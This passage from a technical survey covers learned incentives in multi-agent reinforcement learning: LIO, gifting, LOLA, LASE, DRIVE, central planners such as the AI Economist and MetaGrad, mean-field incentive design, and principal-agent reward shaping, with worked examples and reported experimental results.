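When agents belong to different people, no single designer can choose the best reward for each one, but each agent can act as a principal towards the others by rewarding them. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020; not the Yang of SoBiRL) introduces Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which agents learn what rewards to give. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a network that maps the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to extra rewards for those agents.

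### Why a "give reward" action is not enough

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, an agent gets a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 for moving to the lever, or to the door while it is shut. Pulling the lever earns nothing, so a selfish agent has no reason to do it.

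An agent has trouble learning when to reward another agent if we only add an action such as "give the other agent a reward of 2" and use standard reinforcement learning. Lupu and Precup (2020) studied such actions, which they call gifting, in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. If the first agent rewards the second for pulling the lever, the second becomes more likely to pull it in future, but only after several learning updates, which usually means several episodes later. Standard reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode, so the first agent never learns that its gift led to the benefit.

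What the giver learns depends partly on whether giving reduces its own reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes a zero-sum variant, in which the giver loses as much as it gives, and a budget variant, in which it has a fixed amount to give away in each episode. In the zero-sum variant, the giver sees only a loss within the episode, so it learns to stop giving. A budget removes that loss, but any benefit from giving is still delayed, so the giver still gets no useful signal.

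Gifting is more likely to work in games with several stable outcomes, where agents often settle on a poor one. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proposes it for such games. A temporary gift may be enough, because the better outcome is stable once the agents reach it. Escape Room is harder because the agent pulling the lever would always prefer not to.

### The LIO algorithm

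LIO takes the payment out of the policy and learns it by a different route. Agent $j$ trains on its own extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it:

$$r^j=r^{j,ex}+\sum_{i\neq j}r^{\,j}_{\eta_i}(o^i,a^{-i})$$

Here $r^{\,j}_{\eta_i}$ is the reward that agent $i$ gives, and $\eta_i$ are the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function. The reward depends on agent $i$'s observation $o^i$ and the actions $a^{-i}$ of all the other agents.

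In each round, the agents first play an episode, and every recipient takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on its total reward. The agents then play a second episode with the updated policies $\hat\pi$. This episode shows each giver what its payments achieved, and it adjusts its incentive function to raise

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r^{\,i,ex}_t\Big]-w\sum_t\gamma^t\,\big\|r_{\eta_i}(o^i_t,a^{-i}_t)\big\|_1$$

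The first term is the giver's extrinsic return in the second episode. It leaves out rewards from other agents because the giver's policy already accounts for them. The second term is the total reward the giver gave other agents in the first episode, multiplied by a penalty weight $w$.

The giver computes the gradient of the first term by applying LIRPG's one-step chain rule to each recipient and adding up the results. LIRPG avoids the second episode by reweighting the first. Yang and colleagues tried this reweighting in a version of Escape Room where only one agent could give rewards. The giver earned less, its results varied more between runs, and it gave more reward than it needed to.

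LIO limits the rewards an agent can give others by passing the network's output through a sigmoid and a multiplier. Every reward lies between 0 and a maximum, which was 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2 in the other games. Because the rewards are never negative, an agent can't use them to penalize others. Yang and colleagues chose maximums large enough to outweigh whatever a recipient loses by cooperating, so the designer has to know roughly how large that loss is.

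The second is the cost weight. The incentives an agent gives are counted only in the objective of its incentive function, which chooses them, and are not subtracted from the reward that its policy trains on. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO's incentives are therefore not transfers. The recipient gains reward that no one else loses, which changes the game the agents are playing.

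### One learning step with the cost included

The two-action example shows why the cost weight has to be small. A principal that pays for the bonus and looks only one learning step ahead never starts paying, and it also cuts a bonus that is already in place. Suppose the agent currently picks C half the time, the bonus is 0.5 and the step size is 1. D, which is worth 1 to the agent, is still the better choice, so its weight moves from 0 to $0.25\times(-0.5)=-0.125$ and the probability of C falls to about 0.469. A slightly larger bonus would have slowed that fall. The benefit to the principal, which gains 3 from each C, is, per unit of extra bonus,

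$$3\,p'(1-p')\cdot p(1-p)=3\times0.249\times0.25\approx0.19$$

The agent picks C half the time, so each extra unit of bonus costs the principal 0.5 on average. This is more than the benefit, so the principal cuts the bonus. It would do the same whatever the agent's initial probability $p$ of picking C, because an extra unit costs $p$ and its benefit is at most $0.75\,p(1-p)$, which is always smaller.

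But a lasting bonus of 1.1 would be worthwhile for the principal. The agent would need about 130 steps to reach a 90 percent chance of picking C, and the principal would eventually keep close to 1.9 per round.

Yang and colleagues warn that the cost term pushes incentives towards zero from the start of training, before either side has learned what the incentives do. If $w$ is too large, the incentive function ends up giving nothing, and if $w$ is zero, it may keep giving incentives that serve no purpose. They found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. At 0.001, the principal in the two-action example keeps raising the bonus until the agent picks C about 98 percent of the time, and then starts to reduce it.

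A small weight $w$ fixes the learning signal by understating the cost of the bonuses. If each unit of bonus is a real unit of the principal's money, $w=0.001$ counts each dollar paid as a tenth of a cent. The settings also varied between games. The weight was zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 in Escape Room, but in Escape Room a separate optimiser with a tenth of the learning rate handled the cost term, so the payments had time to take effect before the cost reduced them.

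### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. The game therefore amounts to two copies of the two-action example, with each agent as principal in one and recipient in the other.

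Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game. Let $\eta_C$ and $\eta_D$ be what one agent pays the other for cooperating and for defecting. The recipient's probability of cooperating changes in proportion to

$$\eta_C-\eta_D-1$$

The giver always gains 2 from the recipient's cooperation, so its gradient always raises $\eta_C$ and lowers $\eta_D$. Eventually the gap between them exceeds 1, and cooperation becomes the recipient's better choice whatever the giver does. The proof has no cost term, and adding one could make the gradient point the other way, as it does in the two-action example.

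In the experiment, the agents also observed what both had done in the previous round. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to the best joint reward of −2. Because $w$ was zero, this confirms that LIO can find useful incentives when giving them carries no penalty.

### Escape Room and Cleanup

Escape Room is a better test, because LIO had to learn who should reward whom. With two players, the best joint return is 9, since one player gets 10 and the other loses 1 at the lever. With three players, two must pull the lever, and the best joint return is 8. Yang and colleagues ran each version 20 times, and LIO came close to the optimum in both.

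Ordinary policy-gradient agents failed, either staying where they were or heading for the closed door. Agents with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run, whether they gave a fixed amount or chose how much to give. The comparison is a little unequal, because the gifting agents gave up the full value of every gift from the start.

By the end of training, agents still rewarded others for going to the lever but gave almost nothing to those that went to the door. An agent at the lever gains nothing by rewarding one at the door, so the penalty for giving rewards removes those rewards.

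In Cleanup, a richer game, two agents see the map as an image and collect apples worth 1 each. Apples stop growing if too much waste builds up in a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning the river. Over five runs on each of two maps, LIO agents collected far more apples than ordinary learners or "inequity aversion" agents, whose rewards include a penalty for unequal outcomes. The LIO agents came close to the score of a team trained centrally to maximise its joint reward. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning, and the other picked almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

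Yang and colleagues tested what the harvester's incentive function rewarded by using three scripted partners. One cleaned successfully, one fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one moved about in the river without firing. At several points in training, the harvester rewarded hits much more than misses. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that the incentive function stopped distinguishing hits from misses because the harvester's real partner no longer missed. If so, an incentive function is only reliable for behaviour that recipients still sometimes try, and a new partner could be rewarded for useless shots. Their remedy is to make all agents keep exploring, so that the agent giving rewards continues to see mistakes.

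### Copying the recipient's learning

The standard version of LIO needs the recipients' policy weights and gradients, which a rival's owner is unlikely to share. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which the giver fits a model of the other agent's policy to the actions it has seen after each episode. The giver then uses this model to simulate the other agent's learning step and differentiates through the simulation.

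This version solved both the two-player and three-player games, but more slowly. It doesn't need access to the other agent's weights, but it still needs that agent's observations and rewards, and it assumes that the agent learns by reinforcement learning.

### Steering through actions instead of payments

An agent can also influence another's learning through what it does in the game. Foerster, Chen and colleagues, in *Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its return against the other agent's current policy. A LOLA agent improves its return against the policy the other will have after one more learning step:

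$$\max_{\theta_1}\;J_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2(\theta_1)\big),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2}J_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two agents' expected returns. Agent 2's step depends on $\theta_1$ because agent 1's behaviour determines which actions give agent 2 high returns. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how LOLA agents learn to play tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They usually cooperate if the other agent has cooperated and defect if it has defected, so the other agent gets more reward by learning to cooperate.

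LOLA's weakness is that it assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly predicts the other's next step. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting in return.

LIO differs from LOLA in two practical ways. A LOLA agent has to use the same actions to pursue its own reward and to teach the other agent, whereas a LIO agent can pick apples while rewarding another agent for cleaning. LOLA also predicts the other agent's learning step, while standard LIO waits for the recipient to learn and then measures the result.

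LIO matched a policy-gradient version of LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and colleagues let LOLA make payments in Escape Room, but it succeeded in only some runs. When only one agent could pay, LOLA paired with an ordinary learner found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs, while LIO found it quickly. Unlike LOLA, however, LIO needs a channel through which agents can change each other's rewards.

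### A giver can exploit its recipient

Two LIO agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each rewards the other. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent got the learner to cooperate but defected itself, because the learner gave it no reward for cooperating. Their joint reward was close to −3.

Other steering methods also do well against simple learners. In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) ran a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that included LOLA, M-FOS and their own agents, called Reciprocators. M-FOS practises on many training runs to learn how an opponent's learning responds. Reciprocators track how much another agent's actions have helped or harmed them, and get an intrinsic reward for responding in kind. The table shows average rewards against an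 ordinary learner. The LIO figures are approximate and come from the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

| Steering agent | Its own reward | Ordinary learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (two ordinary learners) | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| LIO | about 0 | about −3, before payments |

M-FOS takes most of the gains for itself, but the ordinary learner still does slightly better than it would against another ordinary learner. Only LIO leaves the learner with less extrinsic reward than mutual defection would. Whether the learner is worse off overall depends on what the incentives are worth. If the LIO agent gave up 1.1 of its own reward to the learner each time the learner cooperated, the LIO agent would get −1.1 and the learner −1.9. Both would do better than the −2 of mutual defection, though worse than with mutual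 cooperation. But in the experiment, giving incentives doesn't reduce the LIO agent's own reward. If the incentives are also worth nothing to the learner's owner, then compared with mutual defection, the owner loses 1 per round and the LIO agent gains 2.

An agent that receives incentives can score poorly even on the reward it is trained to maximize. In the single-giver version of Escape Room, the agent at the lever averaged a total reward below zero, even with incentives included, though it could have received zero by standing still. Yang and colleagues explain that after early incentives had taught the agent to pull the lever, it explored less and less, so it might not return to standing still even when the incentives no longer offset the penalty for pulling.

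The same thing can happen in the two-action example. Suppose the principal stops paying once the agent picks C 99 percent of the time. With a step size of 1, the agent takes about 110 rounds to return to 50 percent, because a policy-gradient learner changes slowly when it rarely tries the alternative. During those rounds it picks C about 100 times without pay. A principal that understands how the agent learns can therefore profit from how slowly it unlearns.

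Similar results now exist for language models. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a model trained to shape its opponent consistently earned more than that opponent in three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. It influenced the opponent only through its moves in the game. An ordinary learner given the same summary of past play did not achieve the same effect.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function. In LIO, a recipient can't refuse a reward, and the giver's objective doesn't include the recipient's welfare.

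### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, liked the LIO paper, *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), but raised several objections. One reviewer wanted tests with more than three agents and a comparison with "social influence", a method that rewards agents for affecting what others do. Yang and colleagues added a five-player Escape Room in which three agents must pull the lever, and LIO reached the optimum of 17. They also noted that computation grows only linearly with the number of recipients. This answers the objection about the number of agents for a simple game, but their Cleanup experiments still had only two agents.

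Their comparison of LIO with social influence is weaker. They cited published results on a five-agent Cleanup map, where inequity aversion scored about 250 and social influence scored about 200 after nearly twice as much training. Since LIO beat inequity aversion in their own tests, they inferred that it compares well with social influence. But their tests used smaller maps, fewer agents and modified rules, and a ranking from one version of a game may not hold in another.

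Another reviewer asked how the results depend on the cost weight, and suspected that agents would specialise less if giving rewards carried a smaller penalty. Yang and colleagues agreed that testing a range of weights would be informative and suggested an adaptive weight as future work. The most important gap is that the experiments do not show how LIO would perform if its incentive function had to account throughout training for the full cost of the rewards it gives.

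The same reviewer questioned the word "decentralised", since the agents can see the global state and each other's actions. The authors replied that they meant only that no agent can optimise the group's total reward directly. A third reviewer asked what the currency of reward would be in the real world. The experiments can't test this, because every recipient in them accepts a number from another agent's network as part of its own reward.

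### What later methods changed

In LASE, a method by Kong and colleagues, an agent gives away a share of its own reward, so the giver loses what the recipient gains. The giver estimates how much better off another agent's action leaves it than it expected from its prediction of that agent's behaviour, and it gives a larger share when this difference is larger. The method doesn't need a tuned penalty on giving, and an agent that keeps exploiting the giver soon stops receiving gifts.

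In four games, including Cleanup, LASE agents received significantly more total reward than LIO agents. Kong and colleagues say that LIO struggled in all four and that the scale of its incentive rewards has to be set by hand for each game. In Cleanup, one of the four LASE agents did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but it received the most gifts, so the agents' final rewards were fairly equal.

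Rewarding pleasant surprises also has a drawback. In the two-action example, if the principal expects C with probability $p$, LASE's formula gives the agent a share $1-p$ of the principal's gain of 3 when the agent picks C. At $p=\tfrac12$ the gift is 1.5, enough to make C the better choice. But the gift shrinks as C becomes expected, and above $p=\tfrac23$ it is worth less than the 1 the agent would get from D, so the agent settles at picking C two-thirds of the time. This may partly explain why LASE agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma stopped at a cooperation rate of about 0.93. LASE is less effective than LIO at sustaining good behavior because it rewards an action for the benefit it has just brought, whereas LIO rewards an action for the change it will cause.

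Another weakness of LIO is that its payments depend on the scale of the rewards. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, found that LIO cooperated at the original payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse when they rescaled the payoffs, even though agents had the same reasons to defect. The payment limit may be one cause. If every payoff is ten times as large, defecting gains an agent 10, and a giver that can pay at most 3 cannot offset that gain.

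DRIVE replaces the learned incentive function with a fixed exchange. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour sends back its own average reward minus the reported one. The reporting agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector reports 0 to a partner that has been averaging −3. The difference of −3 lowers the defector's reward to −3 and raises the partner's to 0. Cooperating then gives an agent a higher reward than defecting, whichever action its partner takes, and this remains true if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten.

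Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on four games, with rewards that grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training. Agents trained with DRIVE kept cooperating, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. With LIO, cooperation persisted in a four-player coin-collecting game but fell significantly in the others. But DRIVE's stability depends on agents reporting honestly. A neighbour that lies about the difference can impose an undeserved penalty, and an agent that wants to exploit others has no reason to adopt the exchange.

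LASE and DRIVE do not differentiate through the recipient's learning, so unlike LIO they do not need to know how the recipient updates its policy. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) returns to differentiation for a harder problem, in which an agent's actions affect its reputation with many others before it receives any benefit. Methods that learn only from sampled rewards typically fail on this problem by learning to act the same way in every situation, much as a "give reward" action fails when its benefits arrive in later episodes. The proposed method instead passes the gradient back through the rules the other agents use to judge one another. In practice it has to learn a model of those rules, just as decentralised LIO has to learn a model of its recipient.

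## How does a central designer set incentives for a whole population?

LIO works only if some agents have an incentive function, and their owners may see no reason to install one. A central principal, called a planner, can instead set incentives for everyone, as a government does with taxes. The planner usually tries to maximize the agents' total reward.

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) let a planner add to or subtract from each player's reward after seeing what the players did. If the planner could add unlimited reward, it could add the sum of everyone else's rewards to each player's own, so that each player would be maximising the group's total. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 3, this would mean adding a total of 6 every round indefinitely, but their planner learned to get cooperation by adding far less.

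### Predicting every player's next update

The players' total reward $W$, not counting the planner's payments, depends on those payments only through what the players learn. The planner therefore predicts each player's next policy-gradient step, $\Delta\theta_i$, and adjusts its own parameters $\eta$ to raise the total that should follow:

$$\nabla_\eta W(\theta+\Delta\theta)\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\,\big(\nabla_\eta\nabla_{\theta_i}B_i\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}W$$

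Here $B_i$ is the extra reward that player $i$ can expect from the planner, and $\alpha_i$ is that player's step size. The bracket measures how changing the payments would shift player $i$'s next update. The last factor is the direction in which changing that player's policy would raise the total. So the planner strengthens payments that push players in directions that help the group. The rule adapts LOLA to a planner that makes payments instead of moves in the game.

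Baumann and colleagues tested the planner on three games between two simple learners, each of which began by cooperating a quarter of the time. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3 and mutual defection earns each 1. The games differ in what happens when only one player defects:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator 0.
- In Chicken, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator 2, so defecting pays only against a cooperator.
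- In Stag Hunt, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator 0, so defecting pays only against another defector.

The planner could add or subtract at most 3 per player. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate after 4,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
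| Planner, then 4,000 more episodes without it | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner that may only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner that estimates returns from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

The planner had the least room to raise the players' total reward in Chicken. Without it, the two players already collected 5.44 of a possible 6 per round, because one usually gave way to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner raised the total from 2.02 to 5.98.

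The last row of the table suggests that the planner may do worse on harder problems. In the other rows, it used the exact expected returns, which are easy to calculate in a game with four outcomes. When it had to estimate them from play, cooperation fell sharply in two of the games, and its average payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, later tried the planner on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a small grid and taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward by 2. The planner again had access to the learners' own value functions. In five runs of 250,000 episodes, cooperation rose above the level of purely greedy play, but the increase varied widely and no run reached full cooperation. In one run, a player ended up much worse off than under greedy play.

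### From rewards to threats

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. It switched because its objective includes a small penalty on the size of its payments, and this penalty is the same for a fine as for a reward of equal size.

Suppose a player needs an incentive of 1.2 to prefer cooperating. A reward of 1.2 for cooperating and a fine of 1.2 for defecting have the same effect on its learning, but the planner gives the reward only when the player cooperates and imposes the fine only when it defects. At the start, when the player cooperates 25 percent of the time, the reward averages 0.30 per round and the fine would average 0.90. Once cooperation reaches 99 percent, the reward averages about 1.19 and the fine only 0.012. If the planner uses fines, the average incentive it applies therefore falls towards zero as defection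 becomes rare.

Redistribution is a tighter restriction, because whatever one player gains, the other must lose. It worked almost perfectly in Chicken but badly in Stag Hunt, where the standard deviation across the ten runs was 45 percentage points. The mean and standard deviation are consistent with seven runs reaching about 99 percent and three failing completely.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that a planner in Stag Hunt needs to make mutual defection less attractive and mutual cooperation more so, which redistribution can't do. But if a lone defector had to give 1.1 to the cooperator, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did. The planner may have failed to find this transfer because it gets little signal. A lone cooperator in Stag Hunt adds nothing to the total, which is 2 whether one player defects or both do, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma each extra cooperator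 adds 2 whatever the other player does. So if the players in Stag Hunt drift into defection before the planner has learned what to do, the gradient that should guide it almost disappears.

### What remains when the incentives stop

A planner may still be needed when it hands out almost no incentives. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation collapsed once Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off, because the threat of a fine had been sustaining it.

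Cooperation lasts if it is an equilibrium of the original game, meaning that neither player gains by changing its action alone. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Stag Hunt but not in the other two games. A Stag Hunt player does better by cooperating whenever its partner cooperates more than half the time, so the planner could stop as soon as both players passed that point.

Results for Chicken varied widely between runs, and mutual cooperation was probably still falling when the 53.8 percent figure was measured. In Chicken's stable outcomes, one player cooperates and the other defects, so mutual cooperation would fall close to zero. The temptation to defect against a cooperator is half as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the players would take longer to reach these outcomes.

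### A planner that learns taxes by trial and error

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022; not the Zheng of LIRPG) took a less specialised approach in *The AI Economist*. They trained the planner by ordinary reinforcement learning, using PPO as they did for the agents. The planner sets a policy, observes the result and reinforces policy choices that were followed by higher welfare. It doesn't predict the agents' updates or differentiate through them.

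Their main test was Gather-Trade-Build, a simulated economy in which agents collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for coins. A house earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each episode has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner can see the agents' incomes and trades but not their skills. In one version, its objective is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one agent has all the coins, to 1, when all agents have the same number.

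Training the agents and the planner at once is unstable. Early on, the agents are so unskilled that taxes and the penalty for labour leave them worse off than doing nothing, and they may stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the labour penalty gradually and then taxes. They also made the planner set highly random tax rates at first, so that the agents learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. The planner failed to improve if it began optimising too early.

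In a one-step economy with 100 agents, the planner found nearly the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which is optimal there. In Gather-Trade-Build it did better than the formula:

| Agents | Gain in productivity × equality | Gain in income-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

These figures come from ten runs on an open map. The formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. To make the comparison fair, Zheng and colleagues searched for the value that gave the formula its best results. That value was about 3, whereas an ordinary regression on the simulated data gave 0.87. One reason for the mismatch is that the formula assumes agents respond to taxes independently. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led it to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of poorer agents who never paid that rate.

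High-earning agents also learned to reduce their taxes by moving income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. The planner still achieved higher welfare than the formula did, but only four or ten agents were looking for ways to avoid tax.

### Differentiating through the population's updates

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaGrad, a centralized version of LIO, which has the same first author. As in LIO, the planner measures the effect of its incentives in a second episode and differentiates through one update of every agent. To do this, it runs a replica of each agent's learning step. The agents also train on the second episode in their next update, so the method needs no extra episodes.

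Baumann's planner uses the policies before an update to estimate its effect, whereas MetaGrad observes the updated policies. In a two-player Escape Room, Baumann's method learned more slowly than MetaGrad and was so unstable that Yang and colleagues stopped its runs early, after 6,000 episodes.

Yang and colleagues also built their own version of the AI Economist's planner and compared it with MetaGrad on three problems. Zheng and colleagues had not tried Escape Room or Cleanup, so Yang and colleagues produced the results for both methods on those two problems.

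In a five-player Escape Room with two agents needed at the lever, the best total is 28. The planner has to give each of those two a reward of slightly more than 1, so the best net result is just under 26. With ten players and five needed at the lever, the best net result is just under 40. Over eight runs, MetaGrad came close to both net results. The ordinary planner solved the game in only one of eight runs, the one with the random seed that Yang and colleagues had used to tune the planner's settings.

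Results were similar in Cleanup, with two agents and ten runs. Under MetaGrad, one agent received incentives to clean the river while the other picked apples, and their total reward came close to that of a single policy controlling both agents. Under the ordinary planner, the agents sometimes cleaned but then competed for the apples, and their total reward stayed low.

Yang and colleagues ran each method four times in Gather-Trade-Build. MetaGrad reached higher welfare than the ordinary planner and a fixed schedule based on US federal taxes, even without introducing taxes gradually. Incomes were less equal under MetaGrad than under the US schedule, but productivity was higher. When taxes were introduced gradually, MetaGrad still beat the ordinary planner, although welfare dropped abruptly in one of its four runs.

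### Black box or replica?

Yang and colleagues object that the AI Economist treats the agents' learning as a black box. Its planner has the same problem as an agent with a "give reward" action, because an incentive's benefit appears only in later episodes. The agents also keep changing, so the same tax rates can have a different effect each time. Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, traces each incentive to the updates it caused in the agents.

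The black-box planner requires fewer assumptions than MetaGrad. Zheng and colleagues point out that their planner can pursue any objective that someone can score, even if it isn't differentiable. It also doesn't require information about how the agents learn. MetaGrad requires the agents' weights, gradients and update rule, and the incentive has to enter their rewards through a differentiable formula. In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues left memory out of the agents' policy networks to avoid complications with second derivatives. They suggest that a planner without access to the agents' weights could fit models of the agents, as decentralised LIO does, but they did not test this with MetaGrad.

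The ordinary planner fails so badly in Escape Room partly because a small incentive there has no visible effect. A bonus below 1 doesn't make pulling the lever worthwhile, so nobody escapes and the planner learns nothing. In the tax economy, agents earn something at almost any tax rate, so the planner has some result to learn from.

The two settings also differ in whether agents can respond to a new incentive before any further learning, which may matter just as much. The agents in Gather-Trade-Build can see the current tax rates, and in the original experiments they had already practised on random ones, so they can respond to a changed rate in the same episode. The agents in Escape Room see only where everyone is standing, so a new bonus doesn't affect their behaviour until they have trained on it. A black-box planner should therefore do much better when agents can see the incentive and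 have learned how to respond to it.

MetaGrad's own weakness is that it looks only one update ahead. In one run on the tax economy, the planner soon learned to tax skilled agents heavily, which made incomes almost equal, and welfare peaked at about episode 1,300. The skilled agents then learned to work less, and productivity fell to its lowest point near episode 8,900. Productivity recovered after the planner changed its tax rates, but the planner could learn from the damage only after it had happened.

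The evidence clearly favours differentiating through the agents' learning in Escape Room and Cleanup, but it is much weaker for taxes. Yang and colleagues used a smaller map than the original tax experiments and episodes a tenth as long. They trained with taxes for about 20 million steps, while the original runs used a billion training samples, which is far more even if each agent's steps are counted separately. Their version of the ordinary planner also failed to beat the US schedule, although the original planner had beaten it. The results may therefore reflect the short training more than any difference between the two approaches.

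### Larger populations

A planner can also improve outcomes for thousands of agents with a single price. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses a classic traffic example. One road costs every driver 1, and the other costs $x$ when a fraction $x$ of drivers use it. Selfish drivers all take the second road because it is never worse, so each has a cost of 1. An even split would lower the average cost to 0.75. Better learning can't close this gap, since every driver is already making the best choice available. A toll of 0.5 on the second road produces the even split, because drivers then spread out until $x+0.5=1$. The average cost is 0.75 if the planner returns the toll money to the drivers.

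Most problems need more than one price, and simulating every player in a large population takes too much computation. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) replace the individual players with a distribution, which records what fraction of the population is in each situation and what those players do. The size of the problem no longer depends on the number of players $N$. They prove that the error from this approximation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so a hundred times as many players means a tenth of the error. The proof also covers auctions, where a tiny change in a bid can decide who wins.

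The AMID algorithm differentiates through 400 updates of the population, while MetaGrad differentiates through one. It runs the updates forward, then works backwards through them to calculate how much each one affected the planner's objective. It recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, so it needed 826 megabytes of memory for an auction with 25 rounds, compared with 16,960 for standard differentiation. With 50 rounds, AMID needed about a gigabyte, while the standard method did not run on a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

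Corecco and colleagues used AMID to train a network with about 200,000 parameters to run auctions, deciding how many goods to sell in each round and what the winners pay. In three settings, it raised more revenue than a first-price auction, in which winners pay what they bid, and than search methods that do not use gradients. With about 100 simulated bidders, actual revenue was already very close to the prediction. The 400 updates compute where the population will settle, so real bidders could learn by another rule if they reached the same equilibrium. But AMID assumes that players are interchangeable, which suits bidders in a large auction better than a tax system in which a few skilled builders matter a great deal. Wei and colleagues allow every agent to be different, but their algorithm requires knowledge of each agent's decision problem.

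*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that learns a model of how the population responds to its policies, including guesses about each agent's hidden skills and preferences, and then practises on that model. It doesn't need the agents' weights or their update rule. In tests that included tax design, it earned more reward from less experience than standard planners, both those that use a model and those that don't. However, its theory assumes that an agent with given traits always responds to a policy in the same way, so the model would go out of date if the agents were still learning.

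All these planners set incentives for simulated agents, and *LLM Economist* (2025) extends the approach to language models that play both workers and planner. People may be harder to predict. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Tacchetti and colleagues found that models built by imitating human responses are unreliable when people expect to be modelled. For example, taxpayers who know that their behaviour this year will determine next year's rates have a reason to change it.

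## What does it cost to steer an agent with interests of its own?

A planner inside a simulation can hand out rewards at no real cost, but a company whose navigation app steers drivers onto an unfamiliar road has to pay them, perhaps in coupons, and has no access to their learning. The payment needed depends on what the drivers give up by agreeing, how much the company knows about their preferences, and how much of their behaviour it can observe.

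### Spending a fixed budget

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, give the principal a budget $B$ to divide among bonuses. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning. In it, the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent has its own reward $R^A$, the principal has a different reward $R^P$, and the principal may add a non-negative bonus $R^B(s,a)$ to any action in any state:

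$$\max_{R^B\ge 0}V(\pi,R^P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',R^A+R^B),\quad\sum_{s,a}R^B(s,a)\le B$$

$V(\pi,R)$ is the expected total of reward $R$ under policy $\pi$. As in Wei and colleagues' model, the agent responds perfectly and breaks ties in the principal's favour. The budget must cover every bonus offered, including those in states the agent never reaches, and the principal gains nothing by leaving some of the budget unspent.

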